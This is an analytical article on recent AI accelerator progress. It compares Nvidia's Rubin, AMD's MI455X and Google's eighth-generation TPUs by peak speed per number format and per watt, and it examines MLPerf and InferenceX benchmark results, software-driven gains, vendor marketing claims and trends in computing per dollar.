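The results also depend on which two chips one compares. Rubin's FP4 speed is 35 times the H100's 16-bit speed, a gain made in four years. The change of format multiplies speed by 8.75, the second die by 2, and better dies by about 2. A presentation could accurately report the 35-fold gain, but a laboratory that used 16-bit arithmetic throughout would see a fourfold gain per package.

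### Speed per watt

Rubin also uses far more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the maximum at 2,300 watts per GPU, up from 1,800 in the earlier plan. The table below gives each chip's peak speed per watt. It includes Rubin at both ratings because some buyers may run it at the lower one, although it might not reach its peak speed at that power.

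| Chip | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | FP8 teraFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Nvidia Rubin at 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin at 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| AMD MI355X | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| AMD MI455X | below 2.5 | below 10 |

At 2,300 watts, Rubin does 1.8 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the GB200, but about 17 percent less 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Estimates for whole racks, which include processors and network equipment, are somewhat more favorable to Rubin. If a GB200 rack draws about 140 kilowatts and a Rubin rack about 225, the Rubin rack does 2.2 times as much FP8 and FP4 arithmetic per watt and the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic per watt.

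"Stalled" is a fair description of peak 16-bit arithmetic per watt in Nvidia's latest generation, but not of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. A laboratory that trains largely in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did, can expect roughly twice as much peak arithmetic per megawatt from Rubin. If it must train in 16 bits, it would need another reason to choose Rubin, such as its memory.

Data centers may not be able to run every chip at full power either. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data center built to its design can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined dense FP4 peak of 1.4 million petaFLOP/s. That leaves 2,500 watts for each GPU, including its share of the processors, network and cooling. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 would be left for everything else. The GPUs would therefore probably run below their maximum power, and the data center below its combined peak.

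### AMD made the same change

AMD's latest chip, the MI455X, shows nearly the same pattern as Nvidia's. Launched on July 23, 2026, it reaches 40.3 petaFLOP/s in FP4, 20.1 in FP8 and 5 in 16-bit arithmetic. That is four times the speed of the MI355X in FP4 and FP8 but only twice its speed in 16-bit, so the ratio of FP8 to 16-bit speed doubled from 2 to 4.

The gain comes from redesigned compute blocks that each do four times as much FP8 work per clock cycle, since the number of blocks and the clock speed have not changed. HMC-Tech lists 256 compute units and a top clock speed of 2.4 GHz for the MI355X. AMD lists 256 "work group processors" and the same clock speed for the MI455X. The MI455X also has eight compute dies, the same number as its predecessor, according to XPU.pub, a site that analyzes processors.

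Better transistors helped. The MI455X is AMD's first server chip to use TSMC's 2-nanometer process, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. This is TSMC's first process in which the transistor's gate surrounds the channel, which gives engineers tighter control over the current. Nvidia has not yet used the process in Rubin, so at least this improvement is still available to it.

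The power figures for AMD are less certain. AlgeriaTech News, not an especially strong source on hardware, reports that each MI455X draws more than 2,000 watts, compared with 1,400 for the MI355X. At exactly 2,000 watts, the MI455X would do 2.8 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the MI355X and 1.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Any draw above 2,000 watts would make these gains smaller.

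AMD's previous step, from the MI325X to the MI355X, was more ordinary. It made both 16-bit and FP8 arithmetic about 1.9 times as fast and added FP4. Unlike the GB200's gain over the H100, it did not require twice as many compute dies. On paper, AMD roughly doubled its 16-bit speed in both steps.

The MI455X now leads Rubin by about 15 percent in FP4 and FP8 and has 50 percent more memory. AMD also sells a version with less memory, the MI450X, which PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* describes as having the same computing performance and bandwidth but 288 GB of HBM. AMD, like Nvidia, has recently achieved large gains in a fixed number format, which is evidence against the idea that only Google is still improving.

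### Google's 121 exaFLOP/s

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, gives 121 exaFLOP/s for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips and calls this nearly three times the previous generation. (An exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s.) It doesn't specify the number format for this figure.

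StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives the 121 exaFLOP/s figure for 9,600 chips as FP4 performance. This matches the FP4 peak of 12.6 petaFLOP/s per chip that Google's engineers list, multiplied by 9,600.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood at 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a pod of 9,216 chips, or 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. This must be its 8-bit speed, because Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, present native 4-bit arithmetic as new in the 8t, and XPU.pub describes Ironwood as the first TPU with FP8. According to i-SCOOP's *Google TPU 8t 8i*, however, Google labels both the 42.5 and the 121 as FP4.

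Google's label may be right, because a chip without 4-bit circuits can store numbers in 4 bits, convert them to 8 bits and multiply them at its 8-bit speed. DataCrunch's table likewise lists the same speed for the H100 in FP4 and FP8. But Google's label hides the source of the improvement.

Gupta and Mugazambi say that FP4 doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix unit. The 8t's FP8 speed should then be about 6.3 petaFLOP/s, or 1.37 times Ironwood's. The pod's 2.85-fold gain is the product of a factor of 2 from switching to FP4, 1.04 from having more chips and 1.37 from each chip's higher FP8 speed. More silicon in each package may account for some of the 1.37.

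| Latest generation compared with the last | FP8 gain per packaged chip |
|---|---|
| AMD MI455X against MI355X | 4.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin against GB200 | 3.5 |
| Google TPU 8t against Ironwood | 1.4 |

Google's chips have recently improved the least in peak speed in a fixed format. They started from about the same level as their competitors, with Ironwood at 4.6 petaFLOP/s and the GB200 and MI355X at 5. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* estimates that Rubin and the MI455X have about three times the 8t's raw computing power per chip.

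This comparison is a little unfair to Google, which may prefer to use more, smaller chips. Buyers and builders of data centers care more about speed per watt or per dollar than about speed per package. Google's statements about power are ambiguous, though. Vahdat claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt but again doesn't specify a format, and the choice of format makes a large difference.

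XPU.pub estimates that each Ironwood chip needs about 1,000 watts, based on Google's figure of nearly 10 megawatts for a full pod. At that power, Ironwood delivers about 4.6 teraFLOP/s per watt in FP8, slightly more than the GB200. If the 8t has twice Ironwood's performance per watt in FP8, it would deliver about 9, more than Rubin at 2,300 watts. But if Google compared the 8t in FP4 with Ironwood in FP8, the whole improvement came from the format, and the 8t still delivers only about 4.6 in FP8.

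The implied power draw favors the second interpretation. Under the first, the 8t would do 37 percent more FP8 arithmetic than Ironwood while drawing only about 680 watts, roughly a third less. Under the second, it would draw nearly 1,400 watts. Nvidia and AMD have both recently raised the power draw of each chip to make it faster, whereas the first interpretation implies that Google cut it. Still, "up to" is consistent with either interpretation, and the claim might refer to a particular workload instead of peak speed.

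Older TPUs improved more. According to XPU.pub, Ironwood's peak speed is ten times that of the v5p, which had no FP8. If FP8 doubles speed, as it usually did in chips of that period, the gain in the same number format was fivefold. XPU.pub attributes a factor of 4 to FP8, which would leave a gain of 2.5 times, but it also describes two 8-bit multipliers replacing each 16-bit one, which fits a doubling better. Ironwood also has a second compute die, so the gain per die was half as large in either case. XPU.pub infers that Google greatly enlarged the matrix unit and lowered the clock speed from 1.75 to 1.1 GHz.

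Google also raises performance by adding dies alone. Kumari reports in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* that the TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in a single package. The package has twice the computing power, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of an 8i, so the decomposition gives a factor of 2 from added dies and a factor of exactly 1, or no improvement, per die.

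The 8i is a better sign of progress. It has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood, even though memory cells of this type have almost stopped shrinking. Part of the tradeoff is slower arithmetic. The 8i's FP4 peak of 10.1 petaFLOP/s is 20 percent below the 8t's, so it would look like a step backwards in a ranking by peak speed. The tradeoff may still be a good one for inference, because the chip can keep more of the key-value cache close to the arithmetic units.

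In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation TPU systems as "coming soon", so customers were still choosing between Ironwood and Nvidia's and AMD's newest products. Google's own laboratory may already have had the new chips, because Google can use its chips before it offers them to outsiders.

### The long-run trend

The usual reference point for progress in chip speed is Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), which found that 16-bit speed had grown by 36 percent a year. That figure predates the GB200, Rubin and the eighth-generation TPUs, so it cannot show whether progress has since slowed.

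A growth rate of 36 percent a year can serve as a yardstick for newer chips. Rubin arrived about four years after the H100, and at that rate speed would have risen 3.4-fold between them.

| H100 to Rubin | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per package | 4.0 | 42% |
| 16-bit speed per die | 2.0 | 19% |
| FP8 speed per package | 8.8 | 72% |
| FP8 speed per die | 4.4 | 45% |
| Memory bandwidth per package | 5.7 | 55% |
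| Memory bandwidth per die | 2.9 | 30% |

Nvidia's 16-bit speed per package has thus grown slightly faster than Epoch AI's old trend, but only because of the second die. Per die, it has grown about half as fast. FP8 speed is above the old 16-bit trend even per die. These results come from two chips, and a trend fitted to many chips would be more reliable. A different starting year would also change the results, because speed rises in jumps as new chips are released.

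Epoch AI's database covers more than 180 accelerators, and most of its speed figures come from makers' data sheets. Its trends therefore count each package as one chip, however many dies it contains. This is the right way to measure how fast the products have improved, but it can hide a slowdown in the underlying silicon.

Energy efficiency has improved at closer to the historical pace. The doubling time that Ho and colleagues reported for GPUs implies a 2.8-fold gain over four years. From the H100 to Rubin at 2,300 watts, FP8 arithmetic per watt rose 2.7-fold, but 16-bit arithmetic per watt rose only 1.2-fold. Chipmakers have kept up the old rate by concentrating improvements on the formats that AI companies increasingly use.

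### Peak speed and the memory behind it

A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its arithmetic units always have data to work on. Dettmers doubts that they do, so Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in peak speed does not by itself refute him. A better test is whether memory has kept pace with peak speed.

Dividing a chip's FP8 speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. The H100 needs about 590, the GB200 625, the MI455X 860, Rubin 910 and the TPU 8t 965. The ratio barely changed from the H100 to the GB200, then grew by nearly half with Rubin.

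Assuming two operations for each one-byte weight and ignoring the key-value cache, a GB200 would have to generate tokens for about 310 users with each pass through the weights to use its full arithmetic speed. Rubin would need about 455. A service with many users can reach those numbers, though each user's key-value cache also takes up memory and bandwidth. With fewer users, some of Rubin's extra arithmetic speed goes unused.

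Memory bandwidth nevertheless improved a great deal. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB200 with the same number of dies, so even a user limited entirely by memory could get answers more than twice as fast. Dettmers allowed for better HBM in his forecast, but this gain is a large exception to the claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Since the H100, bandwidth per die has grown at roughly the pace Ma and Patterson found for the decade before 2022.

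Rubin's bandwidth also shows that a data sheet can change after a chip's launch. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that Nvidia lowered the figure from 22 to 19.2 TB/s in September 2026 without an announcement. SemiAnalysis had expected early chips to reach about 20 TB/s because memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's demands. Nvidia had asked for speeds well above the HBM4 standard to catch up with AMD.

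The reduction looks like a setback only against Nvidia's most ambitious target. According to TechRadar, Nvidia first planned 13 TB/s in 2025, then raised the figure twice. Rubin is still 20 percent above the 16 TB/s that eight stacks of HBM4 would provide at the standard speed. But comparisons made before the change now overstate the gain. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a January technical review that separates Nvidia's specifications from its marketing claims, calculated a 2.74-fold increase in bandwidth over the GB300 and classed it as a specification. With the new figure, the increase is 2.4-fold.

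Peak figures also don't measure how well a model works in the narrow format, how quickly chips exchange results or how good the software is. Makers can therefore truthfully report gains far larger than any ratio between the peak figures in their data sheets, and they choose the test conditions. Nvidia advertised inference on the GB200 as 30 times as fast as on the H100, although even the GB200's FP4 peak is only five times the H100's FP8 peak. The comparison gave the H100s slower links between servers and required fast responses, which magnifies the benefit of linking 72 GPUs.

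Nvidia's claim of a 50-fold improvement for the GB300 over Hopper chips needs even more interpretation. Nvidia multiplied a tenfold increase in speed for each user by a fivefold increase in output per megawatt, so the figure does not mean 50 times as many tokens for the same electricity. The GB300 ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8, and Nvidia labels the results as projections.

Nvidia says that Rubin can train a large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. This follows fairly closely from the specifications, since Rubin's dense FP4 and FP8 peaks are 3.5 times as high, and faster links and slightly better utilization would be enough to make up the difference. Nvidia also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt in inference, which does not follow from the specifications. At 2,300 watts per GPU, Rubin's peak FP4 arithmetic per watt is only 1.8 times the GB200's, and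 its memory bandwidth per watt is only 1.25 times the GB200's. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from links, software and the choice of operating conditions.

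## What measured benchmarks show

A benchmark times a whole system on a real model, so slow memory, slow links and poor software all lower the score. The best-known ones for AI chips are MLPerf Training and MLPerf Inference. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include chip companies, publishes new results for each about twice a year.

### How an MLPerf round works

A panel of experts picks the models used in MLPerf and sets a quality target for each. MLPerf Training measures how long it takes to train a model to its target. In MLPerf Inference, a trained model answers a fixed set of requests, and the score for a language model is the number of tokens it produces per second. The "offline" version of a test makes all the requests available at once, while the "server" version sends them gradually and limits how long each answer may take.

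Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results for peer review. MLCommons (2026) presents this process as a level playing field. In the "closed" division, everyone must use the same reference model. According to the cloud company CoreWeave, that division's "available" category admits only hardware that customers can already buy or rent.

MLPerf's rules let submitters choose the number format. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of its results, lists the accuracy each system had to reach, which for DeepSeek-R1 is 99 percent of the 16-bit model's score. A chip that meets that target with 4-bit numbers gets full credit for the extra speed, so MLPerf scores combine gains from narrower formats with gains from better chips.

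Until recently, published results also included little information about formats. Nvidia was the only company to submit training results in FP4 in the November 2025 round. By June 2026, some of its partners were also using 4-bit formats. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that the June round was the first to list the format used for a result. MLCommons will require this information in future.

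### From Hopper to Rubin

The table below compares measured gains per chip with gains in peak speed. The column for the narrowest formats compares chips using each one's fastest format, which is FP8 for Hopper and FP4 for the rest.

| Step | Test | Measured gain | Peak gain, FP8 | Peak gain, narrowest formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to GB200 | Inference, Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
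| GB200 to GB300 | Inference, four models | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| GB200 to GB300 | Training, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 to 1.65 | 1 | 1.5 |
| GB300 to Rubin | Training, seven models | 1.4 to 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| GB300 to Rubin | Inference, two models | up to 2.5 and 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| GB200 to Rubin | Training, two models | 1.9 and 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's *Speed Demon*, an account of the April 2025 inference round, reports that a GB200 rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens as an H200 server. The rack had 72 GPUs and the server had 8, so each GPU was up to about 3.3 times as fast. That is more than the gain in FP8 and less than the gain from moving to FP4.

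The gain from the GB200 to the GB300 was smaller. Nvidia reported up to 45 percent more throughput on DeepSeek-R1 when the GB300 debuted in September 2025. In the offline results of April 2026, the GB300 produced about 8,660 tokens per second per chip on the same model and the GB200 about 6,750, a gain of 28 percent. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B, the gain was 19 percent. Among eight-chip servers, a B300 server scored 78 on Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, and a B200 server scored 79. Different companies had set up the two servers, and the differences in setup apparently offset the newer chip's advantage.

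The GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 1.42 times as fast as the GB200 with 2,048 chips and 1.65 times as fast with 8,192, according to the times Hardwareluxx lists. The arithmetic units are the same at any cluster size, so the increase in the GB300's lead must come from the network or better tuning. FP4 probably explains much of the rest of the lead, because the two chips have the same peak speed in FP8.

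Rubin entered MLPerf Training in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compares it with the GB300 at equal chip counts on seven tests. Rubin's largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03. The gain was only 1.4-fold on a recommendation model and on a test of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Nvidia's comparison does not list the formats. In CoreWeave's comparison with the older GB200, Rubin's gain was 2.7-fold on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9-fold on the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

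These gains are large for a single generation, but well short of the 3.5-fold rise in peak FP8 speed. They look much smaller per watt. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists Rubin's power as 2,300 watts and the GB300's as 1,400. At those ratings, Rubin's training speed per watt ranges from 15 percent below the GB300's to 18 percent above it, depending on the test. Training speed per watt is therefore arguably almost the same for the two chips, though their actual power draw may differ from the ratings.

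Inference improved more. According to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), Nvidia claims that Rubin was up to 2.5 times as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 and up to 3.7 times as fast on Qwen3-VL. These were preview results from September, before the system was generally available. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives a lower figure of 95 percent faster, apparently on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's "up to" figure may come from a more favorable version of the test.

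The 3.7-fold gain is larger than both the 2.4-fold rise in memory bandwidth and the rise in peak speed in any format. Rubin must therefore have run closer to its limits than the GB300 did, perhaps because Nvidia had tuned the software for it more carefully.

### How Google's chips compare

Until November 2026, there were few benchmark results for comparing TPUs with other chips. In the November 2024 round of MLPerf Training, 512 of Google's Trillium chips took 102 minutes to train GPT-3 to the target, and 64 of Nvidia's new B200s took 193 minutes. The analyst Karl Freund, quoted in Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* (2024), calculated that the B200 was more than four times as fast per chip as Trillium. He called such calculations "dangerous and inaccurate", with good reason, since large clusters lose more time to communication than small ones do.

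The DeepSeek-V3 results allow a better comparison. With 8,192 chips each, Ironwood took 1.70 minutes and the GB300 took 1.53, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Ironwood has no 4-bit circuits, so it must have done its arithmetic in 8 bits or more. The GB300's peak speed in FP4 is more than three times Ironwood's in FP8, but its time was only 10 percent shorter.

The table below adds smaller clusters from the same round. Their times come from Nvidia and from *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the time in hours. The energy column multiplies chip-hours by 2,300 watts for Rubin, 1,400 for the GB300 and the estimated 1,000 for Ironwood.

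| Chip | Chips used | Minutes | Chip-hours | Energy at rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 | 163 kWh |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 | 192 kWh |
| Google Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 | 172 kWh |
| Nvidia GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 209 | 292 kWh |
| Google Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 | 232 kWh |

Rubin is about 2.4 times as fast as Ironwood per chip, although its cluster was half the size, which helps it a little. The two are nearly equal per watt. The estimate for Ironwood divides an entire pod's power among its chips, while Nvidia's ratings cover only the GPUs, so counting all the power for both would probably favor Google somewhat.

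Google reports 96 percent scaling efficiency from 2,048 to 4,096 chips, meaning that doubling the cluster almost halved the time. Efficiency fell to about 77 percent for the next doubling, to 8,192 chips. Nvidia advertises more than 97 percent for Rubin, but only between 256 and 1,024 chips. The GB300's efficiency was about 65 percent from 1,024 to 8,192 chips.

Google also entered the reinforcement-learning test, finishing in 18.02 minutes with 640 Ironwood chips, or 192 chip-hours. CoreWeave used 97 chip-hours with 256 GB200s, and Nvidia used 178 with 1,024 Rubins. The GB200 is not considered faster than the Rubin, so cluster size affects chip-hours more than chip speed does in this test. Hardwareluxx found that adding chips helped much less here than on DeepSeek-V3.

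These results don't support the idea that only TPUs are pulling ahead. They suggest that Google has narrowed the gap considerably, from a fourfold deficit per chip against the B200 to near parity with the GB300, although the two comparisons used different models and cluster sizes. The round includes no results for Google's latest designs, the TPU 8t and 8i, so the measured evidence ends one generation earlier.

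Benchmark coverage of inference is thinner. According to taekim's newsletter post *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google submitted Trillium in April 2025 but no TPU in either of the next two rounds. Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia seem to have no recent MLPerf results. Neither company was among the 20 organizations that MLCommons (2025) lists for the November 2025 training round, and Microsoft took part a year later with Nvidia chips. Buyers considering Trainium or Maia have to rely on the makers' claims or run their own tests.

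### Speed per user against total throughput

SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, in late 2025 as an open-source benchmark that it reruns continually as software changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes tests on hundreds of chips. Each system gets a curve instead of a single score, because an operator can trade the speed each user sees for more total tokens per chip.

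For example, the old invented chip from earlier holds a model with 60 GB of weights and reads 3 TB per second. If each user's key-value cache takes up 1 GB, the chip must read 61 GB per token for one user and can generate about 49 tokens per second. With 20 users, it reads the weights once for all of them, plus 20 caches, and generates 37.5 tokens per second for each. Each user's speed falls by about a quarter, but the total rises from 49 to 750 tokens per second. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the cost per million tokens falls from about $17 to $1.11.

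The new chip has twice the memory bandwidth and three times the capacity. Its apparent advantage depends almost entirely on which point along the curve is used for the comparison.

| Speed for each user | Old chip | New chip | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 tokens per second | 20 users | 100 users | 5 |
| 49 tokens per second | 1 user | 62 users | 62 |

At 49 tokens per second per user, the old chip is nearly at its limit and can serve only one user, because it has no time left to read a second user's cache. The new chip can serve 62 users at that speed. At a slightly higher speed the old chip could not serve any users, and the ratio of users served by the new chip to users served by the old one would be infinite.

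This helps explain why claims about Rubin vary so much. Nvidia first promised three times the performance per watt of the GB300, according to Hardwareluxx, and later 67 times the throughput for agents. In November 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for agents on a new test called MLPerf Endpoints. The two systems ran the open model Kimi K3 at the same response speed, and MLCommons had not yet confirmed the Rubin result, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. Even if the gain is tenfold at one demanding speed, it could be much smaller at slower speeds.

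SemiAnalysis lists the number format and software for each result, so readers can compare chips using the same format. *AI Inference Overview* compares chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 100 tokens per second per user. In July 2026, the B200 produced 117 output tokens per second per chip, the B300 produced 193 and AMD's MI355X produced 57, all using FP4.

The B300's 65 percent lead over the B200 is larger than its 50 percent advantage in peak FP4 speed. Memory may account for the difference. The weights take up at least 800 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight B200s has 1,440 GB and one with eight B300s has 2,160 GB, so the B300 server has at least twice as much room left for users' caches. The MI355X has about the same peak speed and memory bandwidth as the B200 but produced half as many tokens, probably more because of software than hardware.

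A faster chip may still not serve a model more cheaply. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* uses a more realistic test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions with long contexts and many turns. At 50 tokens per second per user, serving a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 10 percent more on the B300 than on the B200, and 48 percent more on the MI355X than on the B200. All three chips again ran in FP4, but each used different software.

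The largest differences appear between servers and racks. Signal65, a consultancy, analyzed the public data from December 2025 in *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* and found that a GB200 rack delivered up to 28 times the performance of the MI355X on DeepSeek-R1. The rack cost nearly twice as much per GPU-hour, so its cost per token was as low as one-fifteenth of the MI355X's. Slow communication between eight-GPU servers limited Nvidia's as well as AMD's, so most of the 28-fold gap comes from the links inside the rack. On models without experts, which need less communication, Signal65 found that the B200 led AMD's chip by a much smaller margin.

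When SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX, it planned to add TPUs and Trainium within two months. A copy of the project page from April 2026 still marked them "soon", and all the chips with results pages in July appear to be from Nvidia and AMD. The FP8 comparison by Shan and colleagues, in which Ironwood had better performance per dollar, is therefore a rare outside measurement of a recent TPU in inference.

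### How much of the gain is software

A chip's hardware is fixed once it is made, so any later improvement in its benchmark scores must come from elsewhere. The clearest example is the GB300, whose inference throughput rose by up to 2.7 times between September 2025 and April 2026, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. Software brought a further gain of up to 1.6 times by September. The two maximums may come from different tests, so multiplying them may not give the total gain.

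Training gains were smaller but still considerable. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took 2.02 minutes in June 2026 and 1.53 minutes in November, both times on 8,192 GB300s, a 1.3-fold speedup. Hardwareluxx puts the software gain over that period at 20 to 85 percent for Nvidia, depending on the test, and about 20 percent for AMD. It also reports that coding agents now help tune kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chip.

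A narrower number format can also make an existing chip faster. In November 2025 Nvidia reported that Blackwell had trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.7 times as fast as in the previous round. Doubling the number of chips accounted for a factor of about 2, and the remaining factor of 1.35 came from each chip running faster, mainly because of the move to FP4. Blackwell's specifications list FP4 as twice as fast as FP8, so switching from FP8 to FP4 seems to have delivered only about a third of the expected extra speed.

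Better software sometimes matters more than a newer chip. TileRT, a program for running models, combines all the steps of generating a token into one continuous kernel, so the chip wastes less time between steps. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens per second for each user with TileRT on a single B200 server, running the model GLM-5 in FP8. That is about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with the usual software. The advantage is in speed per user and would not carry over to total throughput.

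Fu predicted software gains like these, but they can make new chips seem more improved than they are. According to electrikman.ru, MLCommons found that the best DeepSeek-R1 server result per accelerator rose 5.7-fold in the year to September 2026. If Nvidia's 2.7-fold software gain applies to this test, Rubin and all later software account for only the remaining factor of about 2.1. HardverFokusz.hu reports a similar gain of 95 percent for Rubin over an up-to-date GB300.

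Rubin's first results may understate its improvement over the GB300, because Rubin's software was new, while engineers had spent more than a year improving the GB300's. Nvidia says reruns after the November deadline were already faster on three tests, but MLCommons has not verified those results.

Some tests show hardly any progress from either faster chips or better software. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 512 GB300s took 0.40 minutes in November 2025 and 0.4 minutes in June 2026. A 24-second job probably spends much of its time on steps that faster arithmetic and better kernels can't shorten.

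Rule changes can also look like progress. The April 2026 inference round added an interactive version of the DeepSeek-R1 test that permits speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them (MLCommons, 2026). Scores from that version are not comparable with older scores produced without speculative decoding.

### What companies submit and what they leave out

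Chipmakers can choose which MLPerf tests to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different models and system sizes in April 2026, and that each publicized the results that suited it. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test in that round. In September, a cluster of 512 AMD chips took first place on that test, ahead of Nvidia's 288, but the record was for the whole cluster's performance, not performance per chip. AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-V3 in the November training round.

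Record training times are a weak measure of chip progress because they also depend on how many chips are used. The best time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 10 minutes to 7.07 between November 2025 and June 2026, but the number of Blackwell chips rose from 5,120 to 8,192, so total chip-hours increased by 13 percent.

Nvidia can also assign engineers to tune for a specific benchmark, which most customers cannot do. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, came within 10 percent of Nvidia's time for training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin chips, taking 17.65 minutes to Nvidia's 16.12. A less experienced customer might do considerably worse.

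The tests are also small. A training benchmark lasts minutes because it covers only a small part of a full training run, so it hardly tests whether thousands of chips can work for weeks without failures. The largest entry in November 2026 had 10,240 chips, while Hardwareluxx counts 550,000 in Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center for AI.

DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in MLPerf Training, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they would fill about 3 percent of the memory in one GB300 rack. Nesov's claim is about models too big for such a rack, so results for a model of this size cannot test it.

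## What buyers get for a dollar, and what that adds to training compute

MLPerf scores don't account for price, and a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price gives its buyer no more computing per dollar. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Its study covers 24 chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, AMD's Instinct line, six TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and several Chinese chips.

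### The average dollar

The study uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure from American export rules. For each quarter, it adds up the TPP of all the chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = sum of (units × TPP) ÷ sum of (units × price)

Of the two invented chips from the first section, the old one has a TPP of 16,000 and costs $20,000, while the new one has a TPP of 32,000 and costs $40,000. Both deliver 0.8 TPP per dollar, so a company that put a second die in the package and doubled the price would not raise the average. Halving the bits to double the speed would not raise it either. A chip that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect on the average, however good it is.

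By this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's older estimate, which goes back to the early 2010s, was about 32 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. The two estimates use different methods, so growth may not have sped up, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

The growth was very uneven. The averages below come from the study's figures for each chip and quarter, scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

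| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Late 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Summer 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and has roughly doubled each year since. Someone looking at purchases in mid-2024 could reasonably have concluded from a year and a half of almost no progress that chips had stalled. In early 2023 the H100 gave only 27 percent more computing power per dollar than the A100, a chip two years older. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, also pulled the average down. The stall ended when buyers moved to Blackwell.

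Growth nearly stopped again in the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose by only 2 percent. By then Blackwell accounted for most spending, and Rubin had not yet arrived. A flat year between two generations is therefore weak evidence that progress has ended. Because growth is uneven, the estimated rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI fits a trend line through all 12 quarters, while comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40 percent a year.

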